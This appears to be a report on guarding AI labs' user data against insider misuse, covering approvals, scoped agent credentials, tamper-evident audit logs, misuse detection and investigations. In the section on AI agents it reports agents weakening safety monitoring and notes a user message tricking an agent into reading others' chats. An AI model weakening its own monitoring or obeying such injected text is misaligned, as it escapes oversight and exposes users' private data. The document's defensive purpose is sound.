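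The sum assumes that each dishonest employee tries only once. Somebody who can resubmit a rejected request without consequences to a new approver each time has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval in five attempts. A rejected request should therefore stay attached to the account, where the next approver will see it, and a suspicious one should go to someone who can investigate.

The software also has to enforce the rule. xAI had a review process in May 2025, and someone still changed Grok's prompt without going through it. Mandiant recommends that the system require at least two approvals before accepting changes to important code. A lab can protect its system prompts and filters this way too if it stores them the way it stores code. It also has to remove any way for an engineer to edit the live version directly.

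### When waiting could cost a life

If a reviewer sees a credible plan to attack a school that afternoon, people could die while the reviewer waits an hour for a colleague's approval. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of two-person approval where public safety requires an immediate response.

As a remedy, its catalogue also describes an override of the normal access controls that leaves an audit record, for situations such as a threat to human life. At an AI lab, the reviewer would declare an emergency, give a reason and get immediate access to the account. The system would alert a second person immediately, withdraw the access after about an hour, and send the case to someone outside the reviewer's team to check the next day.

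A later check works better for actions that can be undone. If a reviewer suspends an account by mistake, the lab can restore it in the morning. But a false police referral could send armed officers to an innocent person's door that night, before anyone reviews it. For referrals, it makes more sense to keep the second approval and make it fast.

A lab could have two approvers on call at all hours, either of whom can approve a request from a phone. If each answers within five minutes 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss that limit in only one case in 400. The reviewer could then use an override to act alone. The lab would still need the override because a network outage could cut off both approvers at once, but reviewers would use it rarely enough for the lab to examine every use closely.

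An emergency procedure is also an obvious way for an insider to get around the other controls. A reviewer who wants to read a former partner's chats could claim to have seen a threat, and would have read the messages before anyone checked. Urgency also makes approvers less careful, which is why callers to help desks so often say their request is urgent.

The lab can limit the abuse by keeping the override narrow. It should open one account, not the whole database, and it should not allow exports. Staff should not be able to use it to exempt customers from safeguards or restore banned accounts, because lives rarely depend on doing either within minutes. Staff also need to know that someone will check every emergency use, and that they won't lose their job over an honest mistake. Otherwise a reviewer may hesitate over a real threat because they fear the check.

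### AI agents that work for staff

An AI agent that helps a reviewer may need to search chats, compare accounts and draft decisions. It should have its own credentials, linked to the reviewer and giving it less access than the reviewer has. Sharing the reviewer's login is the easiest setup, but it lets the agent do everything the reviewer can, and the lab may be unable to tell which of them took an action.

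Least privilege applies to agents as it does to people. FedRAMP forbids software from running with more privilege than the person using it, unless the provider has explicitly documented that software. That sets an upper limit, but an agent will usually need much less.

An agent that summarises one flagged conversation, for example, could have a credential that opens only that conversation and expires when the case closes. The agent could recommend a suspension but not carry one out. Mandiant similarly recommends short-lived credentials tied to a specific resource for software accounts in general. It warns that attackers target such accounts because companies often give the accounts powerful roles and have few ways to notice misuse.

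Narrow credentials also help if the agent itself goes wrong. A user could write a message to trick the agent into looking up somebody else's chats, but an agent that can open only one conversation could not comply. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent that works for reviewers should therefore be unable to change the monitoring or its own permissions.

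Daily caps matter even more for agents because they work fast. At one record a second, an agent could open 400 in less than seven minutes. The lab should apply one shared cap to all the records a reviewer and their agents open. If each agent had a separate cap, a reviewer could get around the limit by starting more agents. Some agents, such as those that screen every flagged chat, will need much higher limits. These agents should work for the system rather than for any one employee, and staff should not be able to ask them questions about particular users.

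Specialists consider the problem important, though methods for solving it are still developing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields to rank areas of work, and permission frameworks for AI agents came third in importance. The ranking measures opinion rather than the number of incidents. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, as one contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

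*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report what privileges their internal models have, what limits apply to them, whether the models can raise their own access, and roughly how many people have each level of access to the models. A lab could keep the same record for its review tools and list agents beside the employees they work for.

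An agent acting as the second approver could be a useful extra check on routine decisions, since it never gets tired and answers within seconds, but a person should still have to agree to high-harm actions. If the same model drafts and approves a request, both steps may share a blind spot, and a dishonest reviewer could practise on the drafting agent until they found wording that the approving agent would accept.

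## Keeping audit logs that staff cannot alter unnoticed

Even with strict limits on access, a reviewer with a genuine open case can read a chat to sell its contents. To detect this afterwards, the lab needs an audit log, a record of who did what, to which account or system, when, and for what stated reason. The log also needs to be tamper-evident, which means that it exposes altered or deleted entries, even when the administrators who run it made the changes.

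### What each entry should hold

Suppose a user complains in March that someone at the lab read her chats in November. By then the reviewer may have forgotten the case, and the lab may have deleted the chats. The investigator would then have little evidence except the log, so the tool has to record enough detail when someone reads the chats.

| Part of the entry | Example | What it helps an investigator find out |
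|---|---|---|
| Person | Reviewer 14 | Whose access to examine |
| Device | Lab laptop 2207, Dublin office | Whether someone else may have used the login |
| Account viewed | User 615 | Whom the lab may need to warn |
| Fields shown | Two conversations and an email address | What the reviewer could have copied |
| Action | Viewed, then revealed the email address | Whether anything needs undoing |
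| Case number | 9031 | Whether the reviewer had work to do there |
| Stated reason | Possible threat of violence | Whether the reason fits the case |
| Time | 12 November, 14:02:51 | What else happened around then |

The tool should fill in every part of the log entry except the stated reason, because a reviewer who can type in a case number can use a colleague's. If an AI agent opened the account, the entry should name both the agent and the employee it was working for.

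An audit log can easily omit which fields a staff member was shown. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes a log of Google staff's access to customer data. An entry can show that an employee had permission to read the data without confirming that they did. At an AI lab, such an entry would leave an investigator unsure whether a reviewer saw one flagged message or two years of chats.

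The tool must log views as well as changes, because a bribed reviewer who photographs a conversation changes nothing in the database. It must also log views of search pages, because the results may show the first line of each chat, and a reviewer can learn a lot from those lines without opening a chat.

The safest design is to write the log entry before displaying the chat, and to display nothing if the log is down. Otherwise, a staff member could crash the log and then read chats without leaving a record. But a broken log would then stop all reviews, including those of urgent threats, so the lab needs a second log server ready to take over.

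Recording both when an action happened and when its entry reached the log also helps. In Google's sample entry, the two times are 13 seconds apart. A gap of several hours could mean that a machine was offline or that somebody held the entry back.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function is a formula that turns any text into a number of fixed length, often called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to tie each log entry to the one before it:

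1. The log starts from an agreed number, such as zero.
2. When the first entry arrives, the software joins it to that number, computes the fingerprint of the two together and stores the result beside the entry.
3. For each later entry, the software does the same with the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

In symbols, h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i), where H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i. Each fingerprint therefore depends on its own entry and every entry before it.

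Real hash functions are too long to work by hand, but a simple toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number of the account that the reviewer opened, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Account opened | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 482 | 31 × 0 + 482 = 482 | 482 |
| 2 | 615 | 31 × 482 + 615 = 15,557 | 557 |
| 3 | 207 | 31 × 557 + 207 = 17,474 | 474 |

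Suppose account 615 belongs to the reviewer's former partner, and the reviewer changes the account number in the second entry to 618. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 560 for that entry, which does not match the stored 557. If the reviewer also replaces 557 with 560, the third entry no longer matches, because its calculation gives 567 instead of 474. Deleting the second entry also leaves a mismatch, because the calculation for the third then gives 149 instead of 474.

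The toy formula is easy to cheat, because changing 615 to 1,615 would leave the fingerprint at 557. A standard function such as SHA-256 produces fingerprints up to 78 digits long, and nobody has found two texts with the same one.

### Why the lab needs an outside party

An administrator who can write to the whole log can hide a change by rebuilding the chain. If they change the second account to 618, store 560 beside it, and store 567 beside the third entry, every calculation still works. Even if millions of entries follow, a computer can recompute their fingerprints quickly. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, since the first two entries form a valid chain without the third.

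The remedy is to send fingerprints to someone the administrator does not control, such as an audit firm. If the lab sent out 474 after the third entry, neither the rebuilt chain ending in 567 nor a chain that stopped at 557 would match it. The audit firm does not need to see the log, and a real fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries used to compute it.

If the lab sends a fingerprint once an hour, an administrator can still rewrite the entries made since the last one unnoticed. There is little reason to wait that long, because a SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, and sending one every minute would come to about 46 kilobytes a day.

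### The original designs

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) is the usual starting point for tamper-evident logs, though Schneier and Kelsey credit the hash chain to earlier work. Their design is meant to protect old entries on a machine that an attacker might later take over. Each entry carries a code made with a secret key. After writing the entry, the machine runs the key through a hash function to get the next key, then destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over on Tuesday gets Tuesday's key but cannot work back to Monday's, so they can delete Monday's entries but not forge replacements. A separate, trusted machine holds the first key and can use it to check the log.

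This works well against an intruder but less well against an administrator who was dishonest from the start and could have kept a copy of every key. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed instead that an insider might control the logging system throughout. In their design, each machine that submits an entry gets back a signed fingerprint of the whole log and immediately passes it to outside auditors. If the insider rolls the log back and continues from an earlier point, the new version will conflict with the fingerprints the auditors hold. This exposes tampering only if at least one auditor is honest and the auditors keep checking the log.

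Their method also cut the data needed to prove that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million, from as much as 800 megabytes with a simple chain to 3 kilobytes. It arranges the log as a tree: the software fingerprints the entries, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one is left at the top. With 80 million entries this takes 27 rounds, and a proof needs only about one neighbouring fingerprint from each.

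A lab's log would be small by comparison. If 60 reviewers each handle 40 cases a day and each case produces 25 entries, the log grows by 60,000 entries a day and would take more than three and a half years to reach 80 million entries. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so it could have processed a day's entries in about 34 seconds.

Fingerprints can show that someone changed an entry, but they cannot restore the original. To recover it, the lab needs a second copy of the log, run by different administrators, which the tool updates as it writes each entry. Schneier and Kelsey thought their method was worth using only where a machine could not continuously send its entries to a trusted one. A review tool normally can, so the separate copy is probably the more useful protection. The lodged fingerprints can then reveal changes made by the people who run the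 copy.

### What a log cannot show

An audit log does not show whether a reviewer photographed the screen or memorised an address and wrote it down at home.

A review tool's log also leaves out whatever people do outside the tool, such as an engineer reading chats straight from the database. Peiter Zatko alleged a gap of this kind at Twitter. A lab therefore needs to log access to the database as well as activity in the review tool.

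A log entry can be complete and unaltered but still contain a false statement. For example, a reviewer might open a former partner's chats and falsely give "possible threat of violence" as the reason. As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Comparing the stated reason with the flagged message may expose the lie, but only a person or program that understands the case can make that comparison.

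A log entry also identifies the login used, which may not belong to the person using it. In the 2020 attack on Twitter, hackers used stolen employee logins, so accurate entries would have listed those employees. The device and location might have shown that someone else was using the logins.

### Anthropic's log of human review

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of many organisations that had zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six such models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

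Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that, for the organisations affected by this change, only a small set of approved reviewers can read the retained data, and that every access goes into a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify".

That promise is useful, but it covers reviewers and does not mention the log's administrators, who are harder to guard against. "Tamper-proof" is also a stronger term than the research supports. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware that cannot erase what it has written. Anthropic may have such hardware or a well-guarded second copy, but the promise includes no details of how the log works.

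Anthropic has also dropped a claim about copying. Its launch text of 9 June 2026, reposted by lebovic in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, said that reviewers used "tooling that prevents export, copying, or downloading". The claim was gone by late July and still missing in late October.

This does not prove that the tool now allows copying, since the company may have decided that the claim was too absolute. But customers should no longer assume that the block exists. The June and July versions also referred readers to a white paper on Anthropic's Trust Center about the threats to retained data and the privacy controls. The October version does not mention it. A customer who needs the block should ask for the white paper and for written confirmation that it still describes the tool.

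### What customers can check for themselves

Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log, available on request to eligible business customers, that records each time an Anthropic employee views their covered prompts or answers. Each entry gives the time, the employee's team, the message's identifier and one of a fixed set of reasons. For views, the reason is either a safety review or the investigation of an incident affecting the customer.

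When Anthropic described the service in June 2026, customers had to trust that the company would not alter these events later. By November it had added a signed, append-only log, still in beta. On their own computers, customers can use one kind of proof to check that an event is in the log and another to check that the log has only grown since they last looked. A customer who saves the earlier signed fingerprints acts as the outside party and could show that Anthropic had rewritten an event.

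The proofs cannot show that every view produced an event. Anthropic says it has set up its internal tools to record each view, but customers have to trust that staff have no other way to view the data.

Customers can match the message identifier to their own records and see what the employee read. If it was a harmless request for a recipe, they can ask why it needed a safety review. A clumsy detector might have flagged it, but the customer usually has no way to tell. Website owners have an easier time checking the public logs of certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, because they know which certificates they requested.

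The events also leave out the employee's name. By contrast, the sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API*, which covers what a customer's own staff do, includes an email address, an IP address and the browser. Withholding reviewers' names is reasonable, since an angry customer might harass them. But a customer whose messages were viewed 50 times cannot tell whether one reviewer or 50 looked at them. Giving each reviewer a fixed code would solve this without naming anyone. Google also leaves out names but gives the employee's job type and the country they were working from.

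The service also leaves out all of Anthropic's consumer plans, and events can take two business days to arrive, so a view on Friday might not appear until Tuesday. Google turns on its equivalent by default for every Google Cloud organisation. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some businesses will be able to keep the data in their own cloud accounts, with their own audit logs.

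### Protecting the log itself

An audit log is sensitive even if it contains no chats. An entry showing that a reviewer opened user 615's records in a self-harm case reveals something private about that user. Someone who could search the whole log could list everyone the lab had investigated.

The simplest protection is to keep content out of the log. The log can hold a message's identifier while the message itself stays in a store with its own controls. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that the activity feed for business customers would no longer return file names or document titles, which can themselves be revealing. The change also applied to earlier events. It may well have been good for privacy, but it shows that a company can change how old entries appear long after the event. Customers who had saved their own copies would still have the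 names and titles.

Reviewers should not be able to read the log, because they could look up colleagues' cases or learn which of their own actions attract attention. The people who maintain the storage do not need to read it either. Only a few investigators outside the safety operations team should have access, and even they may not need to see everything. Schneier and Kelsey encrypted each entry with its own key, so that a trusted machine could let an auditor read only some kinds of entry. Reading the log should itself create an entry. Anthropic already does this for customers' audit logs, recording each export or download.

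The lab also has to decide how long to keep entries. At 500 bytes an entry, the 60 reviewers would produce about 11 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Deleting old entries protects privacy, since every extra year of entries gives a thief more to steal. But insiders can go unnoticed for a long time. About eight months passed between the first alleged theft by a support agent in Indore and the day Coinbase recognised the incidents as a single campaign. A log that kept entries for 90 days would by then have lost the first five months. Two years seems a reasonable minimum for views of private chats, though no study has established the right figure.

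A lab can delete old entries without breaking the chain. In the three-entry example, the lab could delete the first entry but keep its fingerprint, 482, and anyone could still check the other two. Removing entries from the middle is harder. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that a lab could delete entries under an agreed rule, such as "older than two years and not part of an investigation", and prove to an auditor that it had deleted nothing else.

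## Finding misuse and acting on it

In the earlier example of a lab with 60 reviewers, the audit log grew by 60,000 entries a day. Nobody can read that much, so the lab needs software to pick out the few entries that a person should review.

### Fixed rules

The most useful rule for a review tool flags anyone who views an account without an open case for it. If the tool already blocks such views, the rule can still catch staff who misuse emergency overrides and engineers who read chats directly from the database.

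Evidence on this idea comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses need broad access to records and some of them snoop. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, studied more than 4.5 million views of patients' records at the University of Michigan Health System. For each view, their software searched the rest of the hospital's database for a reason, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who looked. It found a reason for over 94% of the views.

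The remaining 6% or so could still be about 270,000 views, far too many to investigate. The hospital's database often lacked the relevant facts, such as which nurse worked with which doctor. An AI lab should be able to do better, because its own software creates and assigns the cases. Fabbri and LeFevre also describe a reason for opening a record that the same employee had opened it before. A lab should not accept that reason, because it would excuse every visit by a snooper after the first.

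Other rules check for a connection between the employee and the person whose record they open. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes such rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened about 192,000 records on a normal working day in 2017. The rules flagged employees who shared a surname, address or department with the patient, or lived within half a mile of them. They produced about 460 alerts a day, and according to the paper, most alerts of this sort are false. A shared surname alone accounted for 197 of the daily alerts, and a shared surname and address together accounted for 58.

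An AI lab would find these rules harder to apply, since it may know little about a user beyond an email address. It could instead ask reviewers to declare relatives, former partners and others whose accounts they should not handle. The lab could also keep a list of accounts belonging to celebrities and politicians, and check each time someone views one. The list would need protection too, because a thief could use it to find accounts worth opening.

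Vanderbilt also shows employees a warning when they try to open certain records, which the medical centre introduced for well-known patients in 2018. The employee must give a reason before continuing. According to Vanderbilt Health, the warning automatically triggers a detailed audit of whether the employee had a clinical or service relationship with the patient.

Yan and colleagues calculated that well-timed warnings combined with audits would protect records better than audits alone. They used real access data, but modeled hypothetical snoopers who always weighed the risks rationally. In their model, turning the warnings off was best if they scared away too many people with legitimate reasons to look.

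### Decoy records

A decoy is a fake record that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. At an AI lab, it could be an invented user with invented chats. *PHANTOM* (2026) calls any interaction with a genuine decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". That is nearly right, but a backup program or a poorly targeted search could also access one, so the lab should exclude decoys from routine jobs and ask the employee for an explanation before assuming guilt.

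Decoys fail if people recognise them. *PHANTOM* compares decoys made from a standard template, such as a fake cloud login with a generic username, with decoys tailored to the organisation. Three models of scanning software would flag 39.1% of the template decoys but only 13% of the tailored ones. *PHANTOM* tests its own method against software, and an employee who knows the lab's users might be better or worse than the scanners at spotting decoys.

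Decoy records work best against people who take a lot of data. If one record in 1,000 is a decoy, someone who opens 3,000 records at random has a 95% chance of opening at least one decoy, while someone who looks up two dissidents has a chance of about 0.2%.

A bribed reviewer who photographs only assigned cases would never open a decoy outside the queue. The lab could put a few fake cases in the queue as well, each with an email address that only one reviewer has seen. Opening an assigned case would not prove misuse, but a scam message sent to that address would show where the information had leaked.

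### Statistical detection

Statistical detectors learn what is normal for each person or role, such as how many accounts a reviewer opens, at what hours, and how often they reveal hidden fields. They flag large departures from that pattern, so they may catch misuse that nobody thought to write a rule for. They also flag people who cover a colleague's night shift or work through a surge of reports.

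Researchers often test these detectors on the CERT dataset, a collection of synthetic company logs. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes one version with 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted by hand for 70 employees. On data from that version, the best system in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) found 81% of the malicious employees, and 58% of the employees it flagged were malicious. It raised about six false alerts a day. The paper wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise dataset.

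Synthetic data can make detection look easier than it is. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors on the synthetic CERT dataset and on new logs from three simulated organisations, each with 20 employees played by AI agents for a month. The detectors' F1 scores were 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT and 0.69 to 0.82 on the new logs. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

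The detectors did much worse when Yu and colleagues trained them on CERT and then tested them on the new logs. Three of the four flagged everything as an attack and were right 30% of the time, which means that 30% of the test items were attacks. Misuse should make up a much smaller share of staff views at a lab, so a detector that flagged everything there would be right much less often.

Five security experts rated CERT's realism at 1.78 out of 5, mainly because its text is close to random words. They gave 4.20 to the new logs from Yu and colleagues, who had a reason to look for faults in CERT because they built the rival dataset. But others also find CERT dated. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents another rival dataset, points out that CERT has no Slack threads or other records that modern offices produce in bulk.

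Detection has been less successful on real logs. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tried several detection systems on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 58 days in which a team of testers attacked the network. The statistical detectors raised 32,000 alerts a day about new combinations of user and machine, because legitimate staff routinely log in to unfamiliar machines. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, Canale's systems found the testers' activity only once.

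The Los Alamos logs came from a single source and lacked the tables that link people to their devices and roles. An AI lab could also give a detector case numbers and stated reasons, so its detector might do better, but there is little direct evidence either way. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers rarely test such methods on real audit logs, even in medicine, where snooping is a familiar problem.

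A detector may also miss types of misuse its designers did not anticipate. Canale's recommended system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned for, but only 17% of other attacks. Both figures come from a simulated company with unusually complete logs.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a lab's reviewers make 12,000 views a day, of which six are misuse. A detector catches 90% of the misuse and has a false positive rate of 1%, which means that it wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate views. Precision is the share of flagged views that really are misuse:

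true alerts = 6 × 0.90 = 5.4

false alerts = 11,994 × 0.01 ≈ 120

precision = 5.4 ÷ (5.4 + 120) ≈ 4%

Legitimate views outnumber misuse by about 2,000 to one, so even if a detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate views, only about one alert in 23 is real. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) criticises some earlier research on CERT for overlooking the effect of false alerts caused by this base-rate problem.

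| Misuse caught | False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5.4 | 120 | 4% |
| 100% | 1% | 6 | 120 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5.4 | 12 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 5.4 | 1.2 | 82% |

Catching every case of misuse barely improves precision, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 31%. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the lower rate also reduces the daily work from 31 hours, enough for about four full-time investigators, to a little over four hours.

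Six misuses a day would be more than 2,000 a year, which is probably too pessimistic for a team of 60. At one misuse a week, the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 1%. A vendor that quotes precision should therefore have to say how common misuse was in the test.

Fixed rules often do better because they can test something closely tied to whether the view was legitimate. Suppose the rule about open cases catches only three of the day's six misuses and wrongly flags three legitimate views. Its precision is 50%, and one investigator can check all six alerts in a morning. The investigator can also tell the employee exactly why the view looked wrong, which is difficult when the alert is based on a statistical model's score of 0.83.

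Fixed rules can still be imprecise, as Vanderbilt's surname alerts show. The rule about open cases also misses a bribed reviewer who sells chats from genuine cases. A lab still needs statistical detection to catch that reviewer, but it can make a weak detector more useful by adding up each person's alerts before anyone investigates.

If one reviewer commits all six misuses a day, the first detector in the table will flag that person about 37 times in a five-day week, compared with about ten times for each of the others. The detector is much less useful if six reviewers each misuse their access once a day. Canale's simulation supports combining evidence about each person. When the software linked weak signals about the same people, devices and accounts, it found 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems, up from 62%, with the same limit on false alerts.

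Using a language model to clear false alerts risks dismissing real ones. In Canale's tests, models removed 90% of the false alerts they were given but also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale therefore sent the riskiest alerts straight to people. A lab could do the same with alerts involving decoys or celebrity accounts.

### Preserving evidence first

Once an alert looks serious, a few people outside the safety operations team should take over the case. They first need to save the evidence, including log entries, case notes, the chats the employee opened and the contents of the employee's work laptop. The lab may delete chats automatically after 30 days, and any later step may alert the employee, who could then wipe a phone or agree on a story with an accomplice.

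Copying the evidence usually takes hours, so there is rarely a good reason to put it off. But if harm is in progress, such as someone restoring hundreds of banned accounts, an investigator should end the session first and rely on the separate copy of the log.

### Narrowing access quietly or at once

The investigators then have to decide whether to remove the employee's access openly or reduce it without saying why. Removing it immediately limits the harm to users. This is the right choice when an outsider may be using a stolen login, because the outsider may work fast and the employee has nothing to hide. It is also the right choice when the employee can change safeguards or send police to someone's home.

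A suspect who doesn't know about an investigation may reveal accomplices or a buyer, which is a reason to act quietly. After OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, it added a camera there. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the camera then filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. He has not been convicted, but if the account is right, waiting a few days produced much stronger evidence than the device alone.

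When someone misuses a review tool, each day of delay in acting could expose more users' chats. A hospital trial gives an idea of how much misuse can follow when no one acts. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) followed 444 employees of a large academic medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them a warning the same night and did not warn the other 225. Over the seven-month trial, 2% of the warned employees opened records without permission again, compared with 40% of the unwarned employees, who committed 326 further violations.

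One weakness of the study is that an author works for Protenus, which sells monitoring to hospitals. Another is that the paper calls the trial nonrandomised but describes the choice of whom to warn as random. Still, the gap between 2% and 40% is too large to dismiss easily. Almost all the repeat violations involved the same patient as before, which suggests personal curiosity rather than theft of data for sale. A prompt warning may be enough for a first lapse of that kind, but a bribed reviewer would respond by taking more care not to get caught.

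A lab that wants to monitor a suspect secretly can reduce the harm to users by giving that person only fake cases, or old cases with the personal details removed. It should also limit the monitoring to perhaps three days, unless a senior person outside the investigation approves an extension. If the lab can't protect users during that time, it should cut off the suspect's access.

Software can cut access faster than people can, but it makes more mistakes. In Canale's simulation, automatic action contained 17 attacks, typically within nine minutes, and left people with six alerts a day to review. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected innocent activity. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, but they typically took 29 minutes and had to do 76 reviews a day. Wrongly locking a reviewer's session for half an hour is tolerable, so a lab could automate those locks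 and let people decide on suspensions from work.

### The interview

For most single alerts, politely questioning the employee on the same day is better than investigating in secret. An early interview can clear an innocent employee within the hour. For example, a reviewer may have been filling in for a colleague on a case whose number the tool failed to record.

When investigators suspect a bribe, it is safer to collect the evidence and remove the employee's access before interviewing them. Two people should conduct the interview, at least one of them from outside the employee's management chain. They can ask about the work in general before showing the log, since an employee who has already seen the entries can shape a story to fit them. They should also ask about innocent explanations, such as a stolen login.

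### Telling users and authorities

Users can protect themselves only if they know what happened. Someone whose chats reveal a bank balance or a hidden address may need to know the same day, particularly if the employee who read them is a violent former partner. A lab might wait because it does not yet know whose chats the employee read, or because a notice could tip off an accomplice. Coinbase caught individual agents months before it announced the theft, which shows why a lab should not wait until it understands the whole scheme. The lab can warn the users it has identified and notify others later.

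Outside rules set some of the lab's deadlines. The European Union's data protection law generally gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. According to Delaney and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two to 15 days, depending on severity. Reading a stranger's chats would probably not count as a safety incident under either, but giving a restricted model to criminals might.

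Reporting a breach can be expensive. Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state reported a breach in which 23 security guards had allegedly looked through the records of 419 patients. The report led to a federal investigation, and the hospital agreed to pay $240,000, according to The Hospitalist. Such costs might tempt a lab to keep quiet, but if a victim or a journalist later reveals the breach, the lab will have to explain both the breach and its silence.

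### Repairing the damage

The lab needs to undo what it can, for example by returning stolen accounts, cancelling exemptions and again banning swindlers whose accounts the employee restored. It should check everything the employee did for as far back as the log goes, because the misuse probably began before the lab noticed it. In a bribery case, it should also check the employee's close colleagues.

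Urgent repairs, such as returning an account to its owner, shouldn't wait for the interview. Changes to the detection rules can wait until the investigators understand how the employee avoided them. They can then test a new rule on the old log to see whether it would have caught the misuse and how many innocent people it would have flagged.

### When monitoring catches whistleblowers

The first detector in the table would produce about two false alerts a day for each of 60 honest reviewers. If every alert led to an awkward conversation, many reviewers would stop opening difficult cases, and some would leave. It is fairer to keep alerts out of performance reviews and delete them once an investigator has cleared them.

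A harder problem is that whistleblowing can look like theft. Suppose a reviewer believes the lab is ignoring credible threats of violence and collects examples to show a regulator. The log would show someone opening unusual cases and copying material with no current task to explain it. The detector would correctly flag this as unusual, but the alert would not indicate whether the reviewer had a good reason.

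In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI searches for leakers with a tool that could also expose staff who misuse privileged access. Palazzolo, in *Source*, wrote that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT with access to Slack, email and documents. The tool compares news articles with access logs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff put the text into the tool, which finds files or channels that contain the same information and shows who had access to them.

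The report relies on one unnamed person. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone, and its summary includes no response from OpenAI. The company has legitimate secrets to protect, as the recorder case suggests. But if 300 people could read a leaked document, the tool lists 300 suspects, of whom perhaps one talked to a journalist. Investigators may then be tempted to narrow the list by looking for known critics of the company.

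An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate leaking from dissent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher who had criticised the company's security in a memo, said OpenAI fired him for leaking other information and for political reasons, CryptoSlate reported. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, according to Digital Trends. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns. Some of those colleagues may stay quiet even if the company's account is accurate.

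A lab can reduce this effect by limiting what investigators may look for. A search of employees' messages should require a written reason and approval from someone outside the security team, and the lab should log each search. Investigators could search for a person who sold users' chats, but not for everyone who had complained about a manager. Before the lab disciplines anyone for taking information, a lawyer who does not report to the security team should check whether the person was trying to report wrongdoing.

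Staff also need to know what the lab monitors. Delaney and colleagues advise AI developers to share details of their insider safeguards with regulators in confidence, because a public description could help a malicious insider. A lab can tell staff which records it collects and what it uses them for, and still follow that advice by keeping the thresholds and decoys secret.

The most important safeguard is a reporting channel that the investigators cannot search. An outside law firm or ombudsman could run it on its own systems and pass on concerns without naming who raised them. The lab should exclude visits to the channel's web page from its monitoring. Employees should also be able to use the channel from a personal phone, since the lab may record what they type on a work laptop.

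## Vetting employees and contractors

Logs and detectors can reveal misuse only after a lab has given someone access. Vetting people before and during the job can keep some from getting access at all and alert the lab when a trusted person's situation changes.

### What ordinary checks cover

A company hiring a reviewer usually pays a firm to run a background check. Standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. These checks can catch an applicant who invented a job or hid a fraud conviction, but not one with a clean record who owes money to a criminal.

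Private employers in the US may ask about education, finances, social media use and criminal records, according to joint guidance from the EEOC and FTC, the federal agencies for employment discrimination and consumer protection. Employers may not ask medical questions before making a conditional job offer. Once someone has started work, employers may ask such questions only if they have objective evidence that a medical condition makes the person unable to do the job or a safety risk.

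Before buying a background report on an applicant, an employer must give them a separate written notice and get their written permission. The permission can cover further reports throughout the person's employment if the form makes that clear. Some states and cities add their own limits.

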